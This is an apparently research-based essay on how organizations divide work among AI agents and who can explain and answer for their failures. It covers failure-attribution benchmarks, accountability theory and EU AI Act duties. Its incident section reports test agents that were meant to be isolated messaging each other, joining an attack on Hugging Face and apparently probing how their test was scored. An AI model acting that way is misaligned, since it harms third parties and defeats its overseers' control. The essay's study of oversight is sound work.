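If the drafter gets 10% of replies wrong and the reviewer misses one error in ten, 1% of replies go out wrong. But if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the drafter and misses all its errors, the figure stays at 10%. A real reviewer would probably fall somewhere in between, since instructions to look for mistakes can help even when the model is the same. Still, the shop can't calculate the benefit of review by assuming that the drafter and reviewer make errors independently.

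Suppose the shop's model tends to interpret "pending" as "not sent". In the customer care role, it pays the customer again. In the audit role, the same model may agree that the credit was justified. The owner of customer care can add an instruction explaining what "pending" means, but the flaw remains in other roles, such as handling warranty claims.

None of the role owners is responsible for the flaw. The developer that trained the model could perhaps correct it, but may know nothing about the shop's refunds. The shop's list of 20 services and 20 owners therefore makes the system seem better understood than it is, because the model, the most important part, isn't on the list.

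Sharing a model also helps people understand it. If researchers find out why the model misreads "pending", their explanation may apply to all 20 roles, and one correction could fix the error in all of them. A firm that uses one model in many roles therefore needs someone to study the model itself and compare its mistakes across roles.

### Agents that choose their partners while running

In the third arrangement, nobody knows in advance which parts will depend on each other. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes systems in which agents read a task, then choose which agents and tools to use from their descriptions. In an ordinary program, programmers fix many of these choices in the code. The agents can also rewrite the stored instructions and plans that guide them, so the system's behavior may change even if no programmer has touched it.

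In the shop, the customer care agent might normally ask the payments agent about a late refund. Then a customer mentions that she needs the money for a birthday present. The agent searches for help, finds a service that issues gift vouchers, and requests one for $80. The team that owns gift vouchers has never spoken to the customer care team and had no reason to. The customer receives both the refund and the voucher, but the next late refund may go through normally because that customer doesn't mention a birthday.

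Managers can't match teams to dependencies that don't exist yet, but they can do so afterward if the system keeps records. Suppose the logs show that 30 of the 190 pairs of services account for nearly all the messages. The owners of those pairs could then meet regularly, as mirroring would suggest, and no one would have to learn about the other pairs. This works until an agent tries a new pair. Testing before release also becomes less informative, because Drexler's argument for it relied on products that stay fixed.

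The shop could instead let its agents use only those 30 pairs. It would lose some flexibility, but its owners would know in advance whom they need to talk to. Zhang and colleagues see a recurring problem in deciding what to constrain and what to leave open. They suggest components that direct requests or mediate between agents, and files that record what agents have agreed to do for each other. They tested some of the main mechanisms but describe the validation as basic.

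### Does Conway's constraint apply to AI agents?

Conway thought an organization limits its designs because people can't all talk to each other and find it painful to reorganize. AI agents might escape both limits. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) points out that an AI agent can change its specialty instantly, take in the whole organization's context, and cost nothing extra while idle. But Zhang and colleagues observe that a model can handle only a limited amount of information at each step, and communication takes up more of that capacity as the number of agents grows. Agents may therefore face a looser version of the same constraint.

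Dochkina compared ways of organizing groups of 4 to 256 agents by running more than 20,000 tasks. In a pilot with eight agents, all running GPT-4.1-mini, she tried four main arrangements on difficult tasks.

| Arrangement | How agents get roles | What they know when they start work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents choose in a fixed order | The finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 |
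| Broadcast | Agents announce a choice, then decide | The other agents' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | Agents all choose at once | Roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Another AI model judged the results for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The sequential group scored 44% higher than the agents that all chose at once, which often duplicated each other's roles. In a later test with 16 agents, the sequential arrangement beat the coordinator by 12–14% with each of three stronger models.

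The sequential agents chose their own roles, but they also saw finished work from the agents before them, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel. Seeing the earlier work could explain some or all of the sequential agents' advantage, so the comparison doesn't establish that agents do better when they choose their own roles.

Dochkina also compared free and fixed roles more directly, with eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. She concludes that only sufficiently capable models benefit from organizing themselves. But GLM-5 was one of the three models that did better in the sequential arrangement, so capability can't be the only factor. Newer models may give different results.

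Wang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested agents on three sets of questions that require reading and reasoning, and a company-style hierarchy scored higher than a flat group of peers in seven of nine combinations of model and question set. For example, GPT-OSS-120B scored 63 with the hierarchy and 31 with the flat group on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The two exceptions were both on a test of reasoning about long stories, where the same model scored 60 with the hierarchy and 69 with the flat group. The hierarchy processed less text in all nine combinations, by 46–79%.

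The two studies may agree more than their titles suggest. In Dochkina's best arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, as they did in Wang and colleagues' hierarchy, where they plan, draft, review and finish. Later agents in both could use what earlier ones had produced. Groups without a fixed order had the worst results in Dochkina's pilot, and Wang and colleagues' flat group usually did worse too. With GPT-5 mini, the flat group scored slightly lower than a single agent on two of the three sets of questions. A fixed order may therefore matter more than who assigns the roles, although neither study isolated its effect.

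These results show that how agents communicate can change what they produce, as we would expect from Conway's argument. They don't test whether the product copies the organization. That would require comparing the structure of a finished design, such as which parts of a program call each other, with which agents exchanged information. The company structure in *OrgAgent* isn't evidence for Conway's law either, because Wang and colleagues chose it deliberately.

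Both studies measured the quality and cost of the output, but neither measured whether people could understand the agents. An arrangement can do well on both measures and still be hard to follow. In Dochkina's experiment, eight agents invented 5,006 different roles, so someone who had learned what one role involved might never see it again. Wang and colleagues' reviewer, by contrast, has the same job in every task that includes a reviewer. The sequential arrangement leaves its work in order, so a person could read it from one agent to the next, but nobody in the experiment tried to explain or predict the agents' behavior by doing so.

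## Who can explain and answer for what a group of AI agents did?

If a system keeps a complete record of its agents' work, somebody ought to be able to explain that work afterward. Since 2025, researchers have tested this through failure attribution, the task of using a failed run's log to find the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web.

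### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang, Yin and colleagues look for what they call the decisive error. Imagine replacing one agent's mistake with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later ones follow from the correction. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was decisive. In symbols, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

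$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three experts labeled the failures by reading the logs and, where an agent had searched the web, checking the sites it had visited. This took them 84 hours, or more than a minute for each step in the logs, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The models named the correct agent most often when they read the whole log at once, in 53.5% of cases. They found the correct step most often when they read one step at a time, but only in 14.2% of cases. Random guesses would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step.

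The models did better at finding patterns across many failures. In one system with many logs, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A firm could therefore learn which agent most needs work without being able to explain any particular failure.

Later methods are much better, and later tests are harder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which contains 220 failures with full records of what each agent received as well as what it produced. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures with much longer logs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) compared eleven methods on Who&When and nine of them on LongRCA Bench. The table gives the highest scores these three papers report. The two scores in each row may come from different methods.

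| Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs (about 9 steps) | 71% | 55% |
| Who&When, long logs (about 52 steps) | 67% | 36% |
| TraceElephant | 67% | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench (about 156 steps) | 54% | 24% |

Luo and colleagues' own method starts from the final answer and works backward. It links steps where one agent handed work to another, or where a distinctive number or phrase recurs, then gives the language model the linked steps in detail and a brief outline of the rest. Over all of Who&When, this method found the right step in up to 46.7% of cases, compared with 39.1% when the same model was given the full text of every step. Information about who passed what to whom apparently helped more than the extra text.

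The Who&When scores are probably higher than a model would get in everyday use, because the model also received the correct answer to the task. A shop investigating a strange decision may not have that answer. On TraceElephant, removing the correct answer lowered the best step accuracy from 33% to 28%.

Missing records are a bigger problem. When Chen, Wang and colleagues hid the agents' inputs and the descriptions of the system, the share of steps that one method identified fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, which record only outputs, a developer could not reliably tell what had gone wrong. Services that come from different firms can have the same problem, because an outside provider may share its agent's answers but not the instructions behind them.

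Long logs are hard to interpret because an early mistake can go uncorrected through many later checks. In LongRCA Bench, half of the failures continued for at least 48 steps after the error that caused them. In one failure, an agent planning a trip recorded the nightly price for lodging as the price for two nights. Other agents later corrected the food budget but not the lodging cost. To explain such a failure, a reader must distinguish the agent that introduced the error from those that passed it on.

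Even the scores for identifying the agent at fault should be compared with a simple baseline. On LongRCA Bench, always naming the role most often at fault in that type of task would be right 40.3% of the time. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method, which compares a suspicious step with the instructions the agent had received, was right 51.1% of the time, an improvement of 10.8 percentage points.

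### When there is no single culprit

People also disagree about these failures. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators who labeled the same failure chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3%. In 38.1% of the comparisons, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements and removed some unclear cases, so the benchmark has one official answer for each failure. That answer is less certain than a score based on it suggests.

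Some disagreements may be about what counts as a mistake. When the shop's customer got both a card refund and store credit for her jacket, customer care would have waited if the payments service had reported "sent to the bank" instead of "pending." An annotator who considers "pending" a bad description will blame payments, while one who considers it accurate will blame customer care for misreading it. The log can't settle this, because it records what the services did, not which team's definition the shop should have used.

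Who gets the blame also depends on the rule for assigning it. Chen, Wang and colleagues hold a later agent responsible if it was explicitly assigned to catch an error and missed it. If the shop had told its audit service to check the total paid for each return, the blame would move to that service under this rule.

The shop paid twice because nobody had written a rule about the total. An annotator for LongRCA Bench could not give that answer, because annotators must choose the responsible role from those in the log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that collects several experts' views when the attribution is ambiguous. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets a failure have several labels because its causes may interact.

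Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, describe three agents that tried to find a missing character in a computer program. One agent fetched incomplete definitions from the web, a coordinating agent passed them on unchecked, and an assistant made up an answer from them. Correcting either of the first two mistakes would have helped, but the researchers judged that it would not have been enough, so their method attributed the failure to the assistant. This is useful for choosing what to repair, but the researchers warn that the method is meant to support human analysis, not to decide who is accountable.

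### Failures that arise between agents

Another way to explain failures is to sort them by type, and the best-known catalog is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the catalog covers more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups: those caused by the system's design, by misalignment between agents, and by inadequate checking of the result. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the shares at about 42%, 37% and 21%, based on a smaller set of just over 200 runs.

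If those shares are typical, more than a third of failures arise between agents, where an owner who tests only her own agent may miss them. But the shares don't reflect how much harm each failure did, and they come from research frameworks rather than from companies that had given each agent an owner. Cemri and colleagues concluded, in line with Conway's thinking, that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed."

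The systems in their catalog had agents that shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people or firms and keep their information private. Some of the old failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur there because the agents never had one. New failures appear, such as not discovering that another agent has a needed ability, and agents become more likely to distort the scope of a task when they delegate it. A team's experience with its own agents may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when they work with someone else's.

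Groups of agents can fail even when one organization controls them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) examined this case in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They expect business units to automate their own work independently, which would divide the agents along organizational lines. For instance, a personnel agent that processes a new employee would have to coordinate with one that sets up computer access and another that arranges pay. Their main warning is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They describe six ways such a group can fail, and the table applies these to the shop.

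| Type of failure | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|
| Cascading errors | Returns accepts a damaged jacket, and payments and audit rely on its decision |
| Poor communication | Customer care misreads "pending" |
| Monoculture | All the services run on one model and misread the same unusual request |
| Conformity | Audit approves a payment because the other agents already have |
| Wrong assumptions about other agents | Payments assumes customer care knows that banks can take seven days |
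| Mixed motives | Customer care offers generous credits to please customers, while payments delays refunds to save money |

Of these failures, only the cascade clearly starts with a mistake that one owner could correct alone. Reid and colleagues identify the failures so that organizations can look for them, but don't estimate how often they occur. Their analysis focuses on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones.

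A group's success can be just as hard to explain. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, argue that developers mostly build multi-agent systems by trial and error and can't tell which features of the design help. A group may do better than a single agent only because it uses more computing. They propose dividing the group's performance by that of the best single agent with the same budget. A ratio of 1 would mean collaboration had added nothing. If the shop's 20 services only matched one agent with the same budget, the firm would need another reason for dividing the work, such as making it easier to check.

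### Three incidents in 2026

The benchmarks use failures that researchers already know about. In real incidents, somebody first has to discover that the agents did something wrong.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the agents' communications in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

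The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's own technical report, OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI was clearly in charge of the test, but that didn't mean it knew promptly what the agents were doing.

METR's work shows that outsiders can explain a great deal about a large group of agents if the records survive, but the amount of reading is a serious obstacle. At the pace of the Who&When experts, one person would need about 36 forty-hour weeks to read 70,000 messages. Investigators of an incident this large will probably need software to do much of the reading, and the attribution results suggest that they should check its conclusions.

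The incident also shows that a system's real structure can differ greatly from the planned one. The plan had no links between the agents, but 1,200 agents make 719,400 pairs, any of which could form a link. However, these agents were not services built and owned by different teams, so the case doesn't show whether dividing AI among teams makes such incidents more or less likely.

In another case, Meta blamed its partner's configuration for a problem in tests run by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models. That may be correct, but it doesn't explain who should have checked the configuration before the tests began. If each company expected the other to check it, both could have done their own work properly and still left the mistake in place. The public explanation doesn't establish that this happened. The case also concerns a division between companies, which can cause trouble even with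 only one AI agent.

In a case involving Medicare, the US public health insurance program, OpenAI didn't learn until August about access that took place in June, so nobody there could have explained or corrected it in the meantime. The delay is evidence that a developer can lack basic knowledge of an incident. It isn't evidence against dividing AI into services, since a single agent might have gone unnoticed for just as long. A separate team watching each agent's access might have found the problem sooner, or each team might have assumed that another was watching.

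### The problem of many hands

Explaining an outcome and answering for it are different tasks. METR could explain much of what happened at Hugging Face, but it had not run the agents and was not responsible for them. A company can also apologize and pay for damage before anyone has explained it.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the main difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result. One common answer is to blame whoever is at the top, but that person may have had little influence over the decision. Another is to blame the organization as a whole, but then no individual has to answer for what they did.

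Thompson preferred to judge each person by asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. Ignorance does not always excuse officials, who can be at fault for failing to find out something they should have known.

This distinction matters for divided AI because dividing the work makes ignorance normal. The owner of the shop's payments service can truthfully say she didn't know how customer care would read "pending," and the owner of customer care can say he didn't know a refund could take seven days. If the shop never asked either of them to learn about the other's service, both excuses are fairly good. The manager who divided the work has a weaker excuse, because she could have foreseen that nobody would know about the connection.

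The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She found three barriers to accountability besides many hands: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. Blaming the computer is even more tempting with AI agents, because they carry out long tasks and can produce reasons for what they did. But an agent can't compensate the customer or decide to redesign the shop's refund process, so blaming it doesn't settle who should answer for what happened.

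Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from liability. Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm from its product even if nobody was careless. That can help a victim without an inquiry into who did what. It may also encourage the producer to prevent further harm, but it doesn't ensure that anyone learns the cause.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended the argument from many people to many firms in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). An AI product may depend on one company's model, another's software and a third's data, with information passing between them as the product runs. Each company can see only so far along the chain, a limit the three researchers call the accountability horizon. The shop may know the firm that supplies its payments service but not the firm that supplies the model inside it. If the shop asks its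 supplier for an explanation, the supplier could be unable to give one either.

### How EU law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act tries to solve part of this problem by giving different duties to different parties. Its strictest rules cover high-risk uses, which include choosing among job applicants but would not normally include a shop's refunds. Suppose instead that an employer screens applicants with a software company's AI system, which runs on another developer's general-purpose model.

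| Party | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the developer) | Document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need | Since August 2, 2025 |
| System provider (the software company) | Manage risks, make the system keep logs, write instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it | From December 2, 2027 |
| Deployer (the employer) | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | From December 2, 2027 |

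The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the change took effect on July 27. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys, the duties now start on August 2, 2028.

Because these parties depend on each other, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access the provider needs. Conway described a similar agreement between two design groups, though not one required by law. If the model developer knows that its model handles foreign qualifications badly, the software company is now more likely to hear about it.

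This division of duties is less clear for a group of agents. The employer might connect the screening system to another company's scheduling agent, which offers interviews in order of reply, so applicants who can't check their messages at work get none. The screening system's provider may have no duty to test for this, because it didn't supply the combination. The employer takes over a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, but it could be unclear whether connecting another agent counts as a substantial modification. The Act makes each party responsible for its own part, but somebody still has to decide who is responsible for the combined system.

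### One owner, a safety case or an outside audit

The simplest remedy is to name one owner for each group of agents. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, build a version of this into their software. They borrow a management chart that marks each person as responsible for doing a task, accountable for it, consulted or informed. Their program rejects any team with more than one accountable role. If $\rho(r)$ is the mark for role $r$, and $A$ means accountable, the rule is

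$$|\{r : \rho(r) = A\}| \le 1.$$

The rule prevents two agents from each leaving a decision to the other, but it allows a team with no accountable role. The roles also belong to AI agents, so even a team that follows the rule may have no person who answers for it.

Their experiments also suggest that a title does little by itself. Making a different agent accountable changed the results only when the work passed through the accountable agent before becoming the final answer. The change mattered then because a different model was doing the work. The best choice of agent also differed between families of models. The samples were small, and Chen, Song and colleagues treat these results as indications of direction and mechanism. Something similar probably holds for people. If the shop names a manager as the owner of refunds but gives her no power over the four services, she will have to answer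 for the double payments without being able to stop them.

With that power, a single owner has a clear advantage over four separate ones, because she has a reason to write the missing rule about the total. But services contribute to many outcomes. The payments service may also handle gift vouchers and warranty claims, whose owners want different things from it. The shop would then need a way to settle disputes between owners, which brings back some of the coordination that the rule was meant to remove.

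A safety case requires more. It is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and military aviation. For the shop, the main claim might be that no return costs it more than the item's price. To support that claim, the staff would have to list every way a customer can receive money and test what happens when the bank is slow. They would probably find the double payment before a customer did. Four separate arguments, each showing that one service meets its specification, would all be correct but would not reveal the double payment.

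The quality of a safety case depends on the people who make it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. Several organizations had taken part, but their signatures did not guarantee that anyone had looked hard enough.

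AI agents can quickly make the argument out of date. If customer care starts using a gift voucher service it found itself, the list of ways to receive money is no longer complete. The shop could forbid new connections until someone has updated the safety case, or it could use ordinary software outside the agents' control to limit the total paid for any return. Such a limit can be set without predicting how the agents will behave together, but it works only for harms that someone has thought of and can measure.

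An outside audit is a check on what the owner says. Auditors can notice assumptions that everyone in the shop shares, and they have less reason to protect a particular team. They can also follow an outcome across services when no employee has that job. But they usually know less about the daily work, and they depend on being given access to records. The TraceElephant results suggest that auditors who see only the agents' outputs will miss many causes they could find with full records. The shop should secure the right to those records in its contracts with suppliers, because it may be too late to ask after an incident.

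These remedies can support each other. An owner can act on an auditor's finding, and a safety case gives the auditor specific claims to test. But there is still little evidence for applying them to groups of AI agents. The attribution studies measure whether a method agrees with human labels. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether repairing the steps their method identifies makes the system succeed.

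### Does the owner have to understand the agents?

How much the person responsible for a shop's refunds needs to understand about the agents that handle them depends on what she has to do. If she only has to make sure that customers get the right amount, she can correct errors by comparing what they received with what they paid, without knowing anything about language models. Stopping the agents takes more understanding, because she must recognize that something is wrong and know what will happen to refunds already in progress. If she has to promise that an error won't recur, she needs to know how it arose, or at least have a safeguard that works whatever the cause.

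The owner of a group of AI agents could rely on other people to explain what the agents did, as executives rely on their engineers. But somebody must be able to find out, and the owner must be able to make them do it. Otherwise she is accountable only in the sense that she gets blamed.

The AI Act takes a similar middle position for high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and notice when it behaves unexpectedly, but they don't have to explain every internal calculation. This standard seems reasonable for a single system. People who oversee several connected systems would also need to know the limitations of the combination, which may not appear in any provider's instructions.

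Thompson's treatment of ignorance suggests that an owner who could not reasonably have known about a connection has some excuse the first time it causes harm. She has much less excuse if she accepted the job knowing that the shop kept no usable logs, or if she let the agents continue after learning that nobody could explain what they had done.

Automated attribution may lead owners to think they understand more than they do. Suppose a tool wrongly attributes the double payment to the returns service, and the owner has that team tighten its checks. Customers will wait longer for their refunds, and the shop will still pay some of them twice.
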